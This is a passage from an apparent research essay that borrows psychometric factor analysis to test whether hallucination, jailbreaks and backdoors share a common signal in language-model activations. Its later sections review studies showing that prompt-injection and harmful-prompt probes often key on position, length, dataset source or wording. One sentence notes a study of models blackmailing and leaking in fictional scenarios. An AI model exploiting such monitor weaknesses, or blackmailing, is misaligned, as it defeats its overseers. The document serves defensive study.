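*G* is now, by design, the reference group's own factor. Each *S*ₖ is the part of another group that cannot be predicted from the reference group, and these parts may correlate with each other.

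Heinrich and colleagues tried this on questionnaires from 450 people, with three questions each about sadness, poor appetite and trouble concentrating. In an ordinary bifactor model, the sadness questions had loadings of only 0.32, 0.11 and 0.21 on the specific sadness factor, none of them significant. Scores on the "general" factor correlated at 0.99 with scores on plain sadness. We would expect this from the correlations between the three symptoms. Sadness correlated at 0.74 with concentration problems and 0.52 with poor appetite, while concentration problems and poor appetite correlated at 0.40, so the hand calculation gives sadness a loading of 0.98.

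They then fitted the new model three times, with each symptom in turn as the reference:

| Reference group | CFI | Correlation of *G* with stress at work | Correlation between the two specific factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.999 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Poor appetite | 0.999 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Concentration problems | 0.998 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

The three versions fit almost equally well, but *G* has a different meaning and different correlates in each. Its meaning is stable if the reference stays the same. When Heinrich and colleagues kept sadness as the reference but replaced the other two symptoms with early waking and indecision, people's scores on *G* hardly changed (correlation 0.99).

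The drawback of this clarity is that *G* no longer represents a general tendency to mental disorder. Researchers have to propose a common element, such as neuroticism in psychology, and measure it directly. They can then use the model to see how much of each disorder that element accounts for, but they cannot use it to discover a common cause that nobody has proposed.

A narrower factor can also be mistaken for a general one in models other than bifactor models. After Haywood and colleagues abandoned their bifactor model, they fitted a single factor to the same nine measures. People's scores on that factor correlated at 0.996 with their internalizing scores and 0.799 with their externalizing scores.

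Instability does not prove that a general factor is absent, though. *One p-Factor for All?* (Haywood, Baughman and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the same team, simulated 100,000 people using the loadings from Dunedin, so the data had a general factor by construction. The team sorted them into 63 overlapping subgroups by symptoms and factor scores. Only eight subgroups fitted any of four standard models without anomalies, and none fitted the original bifactor model. Haywood and colleagues see this as a problem for a universal p. But when people in a subgroup have similar p scores, p cannot explain much of the variation among them, even if it is real.

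### Symptoms that reinforce each other

On a network account of mental disorder, symptoms are correlated because they cause one another, and the general factor summarizes those correlations. For example, poor sleep makes people irritable, irritability causes arguments, and worrying about the arguments keeps them awake.

Symptoms that affect one another can fit a one-factor model even if they have no common cause. Suppose four symptoms have independent, equally strong triggers, and each symptom settles at the level of its trigger plus one-tenth of the sum of the other three symptoms. Every pair of symptoms then has a correlation of 0.27, so a one-factor model fits perfectly, with loadings of √0.27, or 0.52. The correlations pass the test of a one-factor model that four measures make possible, although the factor is only a mathematical summary of them.

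The two explanations predict different effects of treatment. If a drug weakened the trigger for poor sleep by one unit, each of the other three symptoms in the network would fall by 0.13. If the four symptoms merely shared a cause, a drug that acted on sleep alone would leave the other three unchanged. An intervention can therefore distinguish the two explanations, while correlations measured at a single time cannot, which is why steering experiments matter for language models.

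Without experiments, researchers have looked at how symptoms develop. *The general psychopathology factor (p) from adolescence to adulthood* (Choate, Bornovalova and colleagues, 2022) tests one version of the theory, dynamic mutualism, in which interactions between symptoms strengthen as people grow up. It uses yearly reports from 2,450 girls aged 14 to 21. Pettersson argues that if internalizing and externalizing problems kept causing each other, the general factor would grow over time. But a meta-analysis of 65 longitudinal studies found that it was about as strong in adolescence as in childhood.

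That is evidence against a process that is still building up, but weaker evidence against one that settled early. The process in the example settled early, and its correlations would stay at 0.27 as long as the triggers and the links between symptoms stayed the same.

### Overlapping elements

Correlations can also arise without a common cause and without any symptom affecting another. In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed this for intelligence tests. If the mind contains many small, independent elements and each test draws on a random selection of them, two tests will correlate because their selections overlap.

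Suppose there are 10,000 elements, each varying independently from person to person with a variance of 1, and a person's score on a measure is the sum of the elements that measure samples. Measure 1 samples 64% of the elements, measure 2 samples 36%, and measure 3 samples 25%. Because the elements are independent and each has a variance of 1, the variance of each score equals the number of elements sampled, which is 6,400 for measure 1, 3,600 for measure 2 and 2,500 for measure 3.

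The covariance of two measures is the number of elements they share. If the selections are random, measures 1 and 2 will share about 0.64 × 0.36 of the elements, or 2,304. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives the correlation:

- measures 1 and 2: 2,304 / √(6,400 × 3,600) = 2,304 / 4,800 = 0.48
- measures 1 and 3: 1,600 / √(6,400 × 2,500) = 1,600 / 4,000 = 0.40
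- measures 2 and 3: 900 / √(3,600 × 2,500) = 900 / 3,000 = 0.30

These are the correlations that a single factor produces with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The match is no coincidence. If two measures sample shares *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ of *N* elements, their correlation is

*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*N* / √(*p*ᵢ*N* × *p*ⱼ*N*) = √*p*ᵢ × √*p*ⱼ

This has the form λᵢλⱼ, with √*p*ᵢ as the loading. A measure's loading can therefore reflect how many elements it samples rather than how strongly one cause affects it.

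Adding more measures does not help distinguish the two cases. A fourth measure that sampled 0.49 of the elements would correlate at 0.56, 0.42 and 0.35 with the first three, the same correlations it would have if it loaded 0.7 on a single common factor. This holds for any further measure, as long as the selections are random and the elements are numerous.

The elements that all the measures share are too few to be the general factor. Only about 576 elements (0.64 × 0.36 × 0.25 of the total) belong to all three selections, and they make up 9% of the variance of measure 1, while *G* accounts for 64% of that variance in the one-factor model.

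For mental disorders, the elements might be genes, habits or stressful events. In a language model, they might be the thousands of features that make up an activation. If hallucination, jailbreaks and backdoors each disturbed a different random selection of these features, measures of the three could correlate as though they had a common factor. A search for a single direction carrying that factor would then fail because no such direction would exist.

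### How far the defences reach

In 2023, Caspi and colleagues sought to address the criticism that p is a product of the bifactor model. They used data from British twins in the Environmental Risk (E-Risk) study, who had answered questions about their symptoms at age 18. The team estimated p from the same 12 measures in seven ways, using a one-factor model, a higher-order model and five kinds of bifactor model.

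As in the American survey, the one-factor, higher-order and ordinary bifactor models gave almost the same scores. Scores from a bifactor model with no specific internalizing factor correlated with all three at 0.95 or more. Two other bifactor models gave more weight to externalizing symptoms, and their scores correlated with the others at only 0.69 to 0.92. All seven versions of p had similar relationships with seven risk factors and correlates, including childhood maltreatment, a family history of mental illness, IQ at age five and a blood marker of inflammation.

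This answers the overfitting objection well, at least in its crude form. If p came from the bifactor model's flexibility, it should not survive in a one-factor model, which lacks that flexibility. It does not answer the objection about method, because all 12 measures came from one interview with each twin. It also does not show that p is general. In the ordinary bifactor model, the loadings on the specific internalizing factor averaged 0.23 and none was significant, so by Heinrich and colleagues' reasoning this p was largely an internalizing factor. Caspi and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the sample and content are the same.

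Scores on two general factors can also agree closely when the factors' loadings are very different. Pettersson estimated general factors in eight samples, then reversed the order of the loadings, so that the disorder with the highest loading had the lowest. In a Swedish sample, for example, depression's loading fell from 0.79 to 0.47, and eating disorders were given the 0.79. People's scores on the original and reversed factors still correlated at 0.87 on average (range 0.64 to 0.98).

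Pettersson concludes from this that variable loadings do little harm, which is fair when the scores are used to rank people. But if a deliberately wrong set of loadings yields nearly the same scores, similar scores from several models cannot show that any of the models is right. Two weighted sums of the same positively correlated measures will usually agree whatever made the measures correlate, including overlapping elements like Thomson's.

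Pettersson also tested whether the general factor's meaning depends on which scales are included. Watts and others had removed one scale at a time from a study of 2,498 children and found that the general factor sometimes changed drastically. Pettersson did the same in ten data sets. He compared the loadings before and after each removal using a congruence coefficient, which is 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. Every coefficient was at least 0.97.

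That measure tends to be high when all the loadings are positive. For example, loadings of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 have a congruence of 0.93 with the same numbers in reverse order. Ordinary correlations between the loadings are a stricter test, and they averaged more than 0.90 in nine of the ten data sets, though the lowest single value was 0.31. So p usually changes little when one measure is removed. But Heinrich and colleagues' complaint was about studies that measure different disorders altogether, which this test does not cover.

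Genes could offer more direct evidence of a shared cause. In the E-Risk data, genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in p. This could reflect either one inherited liability or, as in Thomson's account, many genes that each affect a few disorders. Grotzinger and others looked for DNA variants associated with the general factor behind 11 disorders. They found 66 with a bifactor model but only 2 with a higher-order model, and saw little use in a single dimension of genetic risk.

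Pettersson's simulations suggest that their test was too strict. When he made a variant affect both the general factor and a specific one, the test rejected the general factor about 98% of the time. The result with only two variants is therefore weak evidence against p. But the gap between 66 and 2 shows that the choice of model can greatly affect conclusions about causes, even when it hardly affects people's scores.

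Pettersson concedes the most basic objection, that researchers can extract a general factor from data produced by processes that have none, which makes the factor hard to falsify. He argues that it is still useful, just as general intelligence predicts performance at school and work although nobody has settled what produces it. This is a reason to use p as a score, but it leaves open whether the disorders have a common cause.

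## Applying factor analysis to model activations

Factor analysis needs a table with a row for each subject and a column for each measure. In studies of the p factor, the rows are people and the columns are symptoms or disorders. Researchers can build such a table for language models in at least three ways, and a general factor would mean something different in each.

| Table | Rows | Columns | What a general factor would mean |
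|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Prompts given to one model | Scores from a probe for each failure | Prompts that score high on one probe tend to score high on the others |
| Models | Different language models | How often each model fails in each way | Models prone to one failure tend to be prone to all |
| Angles | Failure directions in one model | The same directions | All the directions lean towards one shared direction |

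### Why a result in one table does not carry over

The table of prompts comes closest to a shared signature, because it concerns what happens inside one model as it processes one text. But its correlations depend heavily on the mix of prompts. Suppose each of three probes scores 1 for its own failure, 0.5 for the other two failures and 0 for an ordinary prompt. If the table contains equal numbers of the three failures and nothing else, every pair of probes correlates at −0.5, because a prompt that scores highest on one probe scores lower on the other two. If half the prompts are ordinary, the same probes correlate at +0.70. Researchers therefore have to fix the mix before they see the results, and can't directly compare correlations from studies with different mixes.

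The table of angles uses cosines in place of correlations. The cosine of the angle between directions *u* and *v* is *u*ᵀ*v* / (|*u*||*v*|). The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Two probes at right angles can still have correlated scores. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and one probe's score is the first number while the other's is the second. The cosine between the probes is 0, but if the two numbers correlate at 0.8 across prompts, so do the scores. In general, the covariance of the scores from probes *u* and *v* is *u*ᵀΣ*v*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The correlation equals the cosine for every pair of probes only if activations vary equally in every direction, and real activations don't.

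The table of models gives less direct evidence about activations. Failure rates can rise together across models, as they did in *Pressure Reveals Character*, without the failures sharing an internal signature in any model. Conversely, all three failures might share one signature in every model, but their rates might not correlate at all if some developers trained mainly against jailbreaks and others mainly against hallucination.

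### General factors across language models

Researchers have mostly applied factor analysis to models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in 591 models' scores on 12 tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) instead found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, though in only 29 models.

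Later studies mostly support one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so a benchmark's subject has little effect on how strongly it correlates with others.

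Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better than older ones on most tasks, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance. It still explained 77% after Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark.

Model size also explains part of the correlation between tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by the model's parameter count. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. That seems too strong, since a correlation of 0.48 remains. But parameter count is a crude measure of what went into a model, and a better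 measure might remove more of the correlation.

Low capability could also be mistaken for a general failure factor in the same way. If capability correlates at −0.7 with a model's hallucination rate and −0.6 with its jailbreak rate, capability alone can produce a correlation of 0.42 between the two rates. Researchers can check for this by subtracting from each rate the part that capability predicts, then correlating what is left.

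Capability can also hide a failure factor, because it affects different failures differently. Even among tests of social bias, *Safetywashing* (2024) found correlations with capability from −37% to +77%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge were better at completing tasks (a rank correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

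*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a table of models for the failures compared here. The researchers estimated 134 models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks and then looked for factors. A single factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted badly, with a misfit index (RMSEA) of 0.32, when researchers usually want 0.10 or less. Three factors, which the paper labels refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% and fitted well. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

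This is evidence against a general failure factor across models, but the factors' names may overstate what they measure. One of the two benchmarks that define "truthfulness" tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The two that define "contextual harm" are the only ones of the eight scored by searching answers for fixed strings, so that factor may partly reflect the scoring method. For refusal strictness, models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, so whether a strict model counts as failing less depends on which requests a researcher includes.

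Models are more consistent in whether they comply with harmful requests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found mainly one dimension across 61 model configurations, because models that refused one category of harm generally refused the others. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between a test of harmful multi-step tasks and a separate jailbreak test, after adjusting for knowledge.

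Small samples make all such results fragile. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

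None of these studies includes backdoor activation, which would be awkward to add. A model has a backdoor only if someone planted one, so how often the backdoor activates depends on the attacker's choices as well as the model. Researchers could plant the same backdoor in many models and measure how often it works, but this would measure how easily each model learns a backdoor rather than how prone an unmodified model is to fail.

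### What counts as a small angle

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. In *d* dimensions, the cosine between them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. For an activation with 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this baseline and notes that a cosine beyond ±0.05 is more than three standard deviations from 0.

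A cosine can pass that test and still reflect very little overlap. If two failure directions have a cosine of 0.1, projecting one onto the other captures only 0.1², or 1%, of its squared length. The baseline is also too low for real activations, which share a large common offset and so point in roughly the same direction whatever the text. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found that two random activations of the same type (both text or both images) had a cosine of about 0.75 in the middle layers of one model that produces both text and images. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) measured 0.988 in a Gemma-3 model using 20 neutral sentences. In that model, the average activations for jailbreaks and hallucinations would probably be almost parallel, as would those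 for unrelated kinds of text such as recipes and weather reports.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) proposes one correction, which is to measure the average similarity between randomly sampled activations and subtract it from the similarity of interest. Directions computed by subtracting one average activation from another do not need this correction, because any offset shared by all activations appears in both averages and cancels.

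But subtraction can create a new overlap if researchers use the same normal prompts for every failure. Let *a* and *b* be the average activations for two failures and *n* the average for the normal prompts, all measured from the common offset. Suppose these three vectors are at right angles to each other and have length 1, so the failures have nothing in common. The two failure directions are *a* − *n* and *b* − *n*. Their dot product is *n*ᵀ*n* = 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. That is more than 30 standard deviations above the chance baseline, and it comes entirely from the shared normal prompts.

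Activations also vary far more along some directions than others. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine between two tokens' activations. If nearly all the variation were spread evenly over 100 directions, cosines between unrelated differences would have a standard deviation of about 1/√100 = 0.1, not 0.016.

Shuffling the labels gives a better baseline. The researcher pools all the prompts, divides them at random into groups of the original sizes, and computes "failure directions" for these groups exactly as before, including any sharing of normal prompts. Repeating this a thousand times shows what cosines the procedure produces when the labels are random.

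Even a well-calibrated cosine is a weak predictor of what steering will do. Zeng and colleagues took directions for concepts such as emotion and age from text and from images, and tested whether directions from one could steer output in the other. The cosine between the two directions predicted success only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.38). In one model, Emu3.5, the cosines were close to zero for every concept except colour. Yet in that model's late layers, image directions had on average 87% as much effect on text as text directions did. Near-zero cosines between directions would therefore not rule out that they control the same behaviour.

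### Measuring each failure on several kinds of data

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design to separate what a test measures from how it measures it. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used the design to check personality questionnaires given to language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used the models as its subjects.

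For the question here, the traits would be the three failures and the methods would be three kinds of dataset. The datasets might be short prompts made from a template, long documents that end in a question, and recorded conversations with real users. Every failure has to appear in every kind, with its own normal examples in the same format. The researcher trains one probe on each of the nine combinations, runs all nine on the same pool of fresh prompts, and correlates their scores. (The design also works for the other two tables, with nine failure rates or nine directions.)

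Nine probes give 36 correlations, which fall into three groups. Nine are between probes for the same failure trained on different kinds of data, nine are between probes for different failures trained on the same kind of data, and 18 are between probes that differ in both. Here are two invented sets of averages:

| | Same failure, different data | Different failure, same data | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
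| Artefact | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| General factor | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

A researcher with only one kind of data would see only the middle column and find more support for a general factor in the row where the correlations are mostly an artefact.

To see why the last column matters most, suppose each probe's score is the sum of four uncorrelated parts: a general part, a part specific to the failure, a part specific to the kind of data, and error. Each score has a total variance of 1, and the first three parts have variances *g*, *f* and *m*. If two probes differ in both failure and kind of data, their scores share only the general part, so their correlation is *g*. The correlation is *g* + *f* if the probes share only the failure, and *g* + *m* if they share only the kind of data.

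In the first row, *g* is 0.10, *f* is 0.50 and *m* is 0.40, so the kind of data accounts for four times as much of each score as anything common to the three failures. (These parts add up to 1, but real scores would also include error.) In the second row, *g* is 0.40, *f* is 0.20 and *m* is only 0.05.

Campbell and Fiske's criteria, set out in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), would not distinguish the two rows. The criteria require measures of the same trait to correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, and 0.60 is the highest figure in both rows. They suit psychologists who want to show that their traits are distinct. For finding a common dimension, the useful comparison is between the last two columns. The kind of data created most of the correlation between different failures if that correlation falls to nearly zero when the data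 also differ, and did not create it if the correlation barely falls.

Factor analysis works here only if the three kinds of data do not share a flaw. For example, if failure prompts were longer than normal ones in all three, length would raise all 36 correlations and look like a general factor. Three failures are also too few to test how well a single factor fits, so researchers should add a fourth, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

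Results can also change with the sample. *EviDial* (2026) applied the design to judgements of whether nine symptoms of depression could be assessed, with five protocols as the methods. Judgements of the same symptom correlated at 0.74 across protocols, and judgements of different symptoms correlated at 0.31 within a protocol. But the correlation between different symptoms was 0.51 in the Chinese-language data and 0.05 in the English-language data, so the symptoms looked connected only in the Chinese-language data.

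*EviDial* also subtracted each participant's average, which lowered the correlation from 0.31 to −0.07. Using this method to remove a general factor would be misleading with only three failures. Subtracting the average from three unrelated scores of equal variance makes them correlate at −0.5, because the remainders must add up to zero.

### Simulation, transfer and steering

Researchers can first check a general factor by comparing it with data that have none. In parallel analysis, they generate many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and keep only the factors that explain more variance than those from the random tables. They express this variance as an eigenvalue, where 1 equals the variance of one measure. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which proposes a general factor of creativity across 83 models, reports a first eigenvalue of 4.89 out of a possible 6. In 95% of 1,000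 random tables, the first eigenvalue was no more than 1.53.

A table with no general factor can still pass parallel analysis, though, because the random data used for comparison contain no correlations of any kind. Removing the small general part of the artefact row, for example, changes its three averages to 0.50, 0.40 and 0. Each probe still correlates with four of the other eight, so the first eigenvalue is 1 + 2 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.40 = 2.8, or 31% of the total variance. In random data with nine measures and 1,000 prompts, it would be only about 1.2.

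The simulated data should include the failure-specific and data-specific parts and leave out only the general factor. The researcher then fits the same model to the real and simulated tables and checks whether the loadings on the general factor are larger in the real table. The researcher can also simulate data with a general factor to estimate how often a study of that size would miss it.

A researcher can test transfer between failures without a factor model. They train a probe on two failures and test it, unchanged, on the third, then repeat this with each failure left out in turn. The test data should also be of a kind that the probe has not seen, because otherwise the probe may transfer by detecting the format. The researcher then trains a second probe on the left-out failure itself, using the same kinds of training data as for the first. The second probe's performance is a realistic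 ceiling for the first's, because it is also tested on a new kind of data, but on the same failure it was trained on.

Steering tests whether the common dimension has a causal effect. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing study, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, which tested whether a single disposition to take risks controls both what a model reports about itself and how it acts. They built directions in nine ways, added them to the activations of four open models, and measured the effects on two questionnaires and two gambling tasks. They counted an effect only if it clearly exceeded the effects of random directions.

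Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions built from descriptions of personality changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed their gambling in none of 40. Directions built from the models' own choices in a task changed gambling in all 16 tests and had weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Only directions built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" often changed both, which suggested that questionnaire answers and gambling had a common control. But when the researchers removed the parts of those directions that matched 12 superficial cues, such as large quantities, only 32% of the effect on gambling remained, too little to distinguish from the effect of random directions.

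A direction made by combining others can change several behaviors even if they have no common control. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined a direction that changed gambling with one that changed questionnaire answers, the result moved both the same way in 91% of cases, although the two original directions were nearly at right angles. A researcher who averaged the hallucination, jailbreak and backdoor directions could likewise change all three failures without finding anything common to them. Building the steering direction from two failures and measuring its effect on the third would avoid this problem.

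Removing a direction from the activations has a different problem, because the model may also use that direction for something else. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the superficial cues from the models' activations, steering no longer changed the questionnaire answers, but the unsteered answers changed too. Steering might therefore have stopped working because the removal damaged the models' ability to answer.

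### What would count against a common dimension

Before reading anything into a negative result, researchers need evidence that their probes work. If probes for the same failure correlate at only 0.1 across kinds of data, low correlations between failures are no surprise. But if the correlations within each failure are strong, any of these results would count against a common dimension:

- Probes that differ in both failure and data correlate at close to zero.
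- The general loadings are no larger than in simulated data without a general factor, in a study large enough to detect one.
- A probe trained on two failures stays near an AUROC of 0.5 on the third, while the comparison probe trained on that failure does well.
- A direction built from two failures changes the third no more than random directions of the same strength do.

The first three would be evidence against a common trace in the activations, and the last would be evidence only against common control. If a test failed only when hallucination was involved, a narrower factor could still link jailbreaks and backdoors.

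Near-zero cosines between failure directions would be weaker evidence, and near-zero correlations between failure rates across models weaker still.

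## How the choice of data can create a shared signal

Jailbreak prompts and backdoor triggers are often odd text, and researchers commonly compare them with everyday requests, as Zhou and colleagues did with their 100 jailbreak prompts. A probe trained on such a comparison may learn to detect oddness. It would then transfer to any other failure whose test prompts are odd in a similar way, and researchers could mistake the transfer for evidence of a common dimension of failure.

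### A worked example with two vectors

Suppose the prompts for each failure shift the average activation by 2*u* + *v* relative to ordinary prompts. The vector *u* represents unusualness, which all the failure datasets share, and *v* is specific to each failure (*v*₁ for jailbreaks and *v*₂ for backdoors). These vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Individual activations vary around their average with a variance of 1 in every direction.

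The dot product of the two shifts is 4, because only the *u* parts overlap, and each shift has length √(2² + 1²) = √5. Their cosine is therefore 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8, although the failures share nothing. Giving each failure its own set of normal prompts would not lower the cosine if those prompts were all ordinary. Shuffling the labels would not expose the problem either, because the failure prompts do differ from the normal ones.

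Now train a linear probe to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. When activations vary equally in every direction, the best probe points along the jailbreak shift, and its scores have a standard deviation of 1. If two groups have average scores δ apart, and each group's scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC is Φ(δ/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The same probe, left unchanged, gives these results:

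| Comparison | δ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and ordinary prompts | 5/√5 = 2.24 | 0.94 |
| Triggered prompts and ordinary prompts | 4/√5 = 1.79 | 0.90 |
| Harmless unusual prompts and ordinary prompts | 4/√5 = 1.79 | 0.90 |
| Jailbreaks and harmless unusual prompts | 1/√5 = 0.45 | 0.62 |

The probe scores harmless but unusual inputs exactly as high as triggered prompts, so its result of 0.90 on backdoors is not evidence that it detects anything specific to backdoors.

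Using matched negatives removes the apparent shared signal. If the normal examples are as unusual as the failure examples, *u* appears in both averages and cancels, which leaves a shift of *v*₁ for jailbreaks and *v*₂ for backdoors. A probe trained on jailbreaks with matched negatives scores 0.76 on jailbreaks and 0.50 on backdoors. The earlier probe scored 0.94 on the unmatched jailbreak test but only 0.62 on the matched one, so 0.76 is an improvement. The earlier probe didn't use the better jailbreak signal in the activations because unusualness was easier to learn.

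Adding more failures does not help if their prompts are also unusual, just as a fourth rating by the same parent did not help in the childhood disorders example. Averaging the shifts to find a general "failure direction" makes the problem worse, because it partly cancels the *v* parts but leaves the *u* parts intact. The average of three shifts has a cosine of 0.96 with *u*.

The example assumes that unusualness is a single direction. Real text can be unusual because it is long, misspelled or written as a film script, and datasets that are unusual in different ways would overlap less.

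### Probes that learned the position of an attack

The best-documented real case involves another failure, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads while it works, such as an email. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a standard method for detecting it, which applies a linear probe to the model's activations just before it replies. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) checked what such probes learn. They ran six open models as agents (systems that carry out tasks using tools) in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications, and collected about 23,000 runs per model.

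In the standard test, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read injected text, and the negatives are other moments from the same attacked runs. But the injections arrive at predictable points and usually make the text longer. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier that had no access to the model and used only seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. It reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. Using position alone, it reached 0.80 to 0.86.

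They then built two kinds of matched negative. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task with no injection. A look-alike puts a harmless notice inside the attack's formatting. The table shows medians over the six models, in applications from the probes' training data.

| Probe | AUROC, attack against clean twin | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 80% | 98% |
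| New classifier, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% |
| New classifier, matched negatives added | 0.98 | 17% | 11% |

The standard probe had learned something about injections, because otherwise it would have scored 0.50 against the twins. Most of the fall in false alarms came from the data rather than the classifier. The standard test could not have shown any of this, since all three probes scored close to 1.00 on it.

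Adding unmatched harmless examples worked less well than adding matched ones. In a separate comparison, 57% of twins were flagged at first. Adding twins to the training data cut this to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut it only to 45%.

Matching also removes only the differences researchers think to match. All the training look-alikes used one attack template. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other templates, the improved probe still flagged 49% of them. The simulated attackers also reuse the same bank account or email address within an application, so part of the 0.98 may come from recognising these strings. In new applications, which shared none of those strings, the figure was 0.92.

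Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in an agent that works from screenshots. Their probe detected a malicious banner pasted onto a web page with an AUC of 0.998. They replaced the message with gibberish of the same length, in the same font, colour and place. The probe could not reliably rank the real attack above the gibberish, though with only 20 pairs the test could have missed a moderate difference.

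### Harmless text from different sources

A probe may also learn where a prompt came from. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained two probes to detect harmful prompts from the activations of Vicuna-7B, an open model. One probe read an early layer and the other a middle layer. They tested the probes on harm and also checked whether the probes' scores separated two collections of harmless prompts.

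| AUROC | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| Two harmless collections | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe responded more to the source of a prompt than to harm. If a study took its failure examples from one of these collections and its normal examples from the other, this probe would seem to detect the failure well even if no failure occurred. The middle-layer probe detected harm well but was still sensitive to the source, so a high score on detecting harm does not rule out sensitivity to the source.

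The source of the data also affects thresholds. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold so that it blocked about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At the same threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark. Those prompts are counterparts to the benchmark's harmful ones, so similar topics may explain part of the increase.

### Testing on datasets left out of training

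Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the problem on a larger scale, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

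Recognising a prompt's dataset was often enough to tell whether the prompt was malicious. After Fomin merged two near-identical datasets, 11 of the 17 were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, and a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from sparse autoencoder features with 96.6% accuracy. Dataset recognition cannot fully explain the gap, however, because the gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Deleting 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Another possible cause is that a new dataset contains kinds of attack the probe has never seen.

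The score of 0.912 is well above chance, so something carries over from one dataset to another. It could be harmfulness or some other property that most attack datasets share.

Fomin also tried to remove the dataset information. Projecting out the 16 directions that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, while projecting out 16 random directions changed it by about 0.02 points. In the worked example, *u* and *v* are at right angles, so researchers could subtract *u* without changing *v*. The corresponding directions in Fomin's activations seem to overlap, so subtracting one removes some of the other. This overlap is a reason to collect matched data instead of correcting the activations afterwards.

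How researchers prompt the model also affects how well a signal transfers between datasets. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that asking the model to classify its input made malicious and harmless prompts easier to separate across datasets, even when the labels were meaningless. A model may therefore be able to represent the distinction more generally even if transfer is poor under one prompt.

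Rewriting prompts gives more direct evidence of what a probe has learned. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on malicious and harmless prompts, then replaced the harmful content while keeping the grammar and length, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama-3.1-8B probe classified only 20.6% of the harmless rewrites of one dataset as harmless. After the team paraphrased the same rewrites to change their form, it classified 96.0% as harmless. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate on most of the original datasets, so the probes could have performed well on those datasets by learning surface wording alone.

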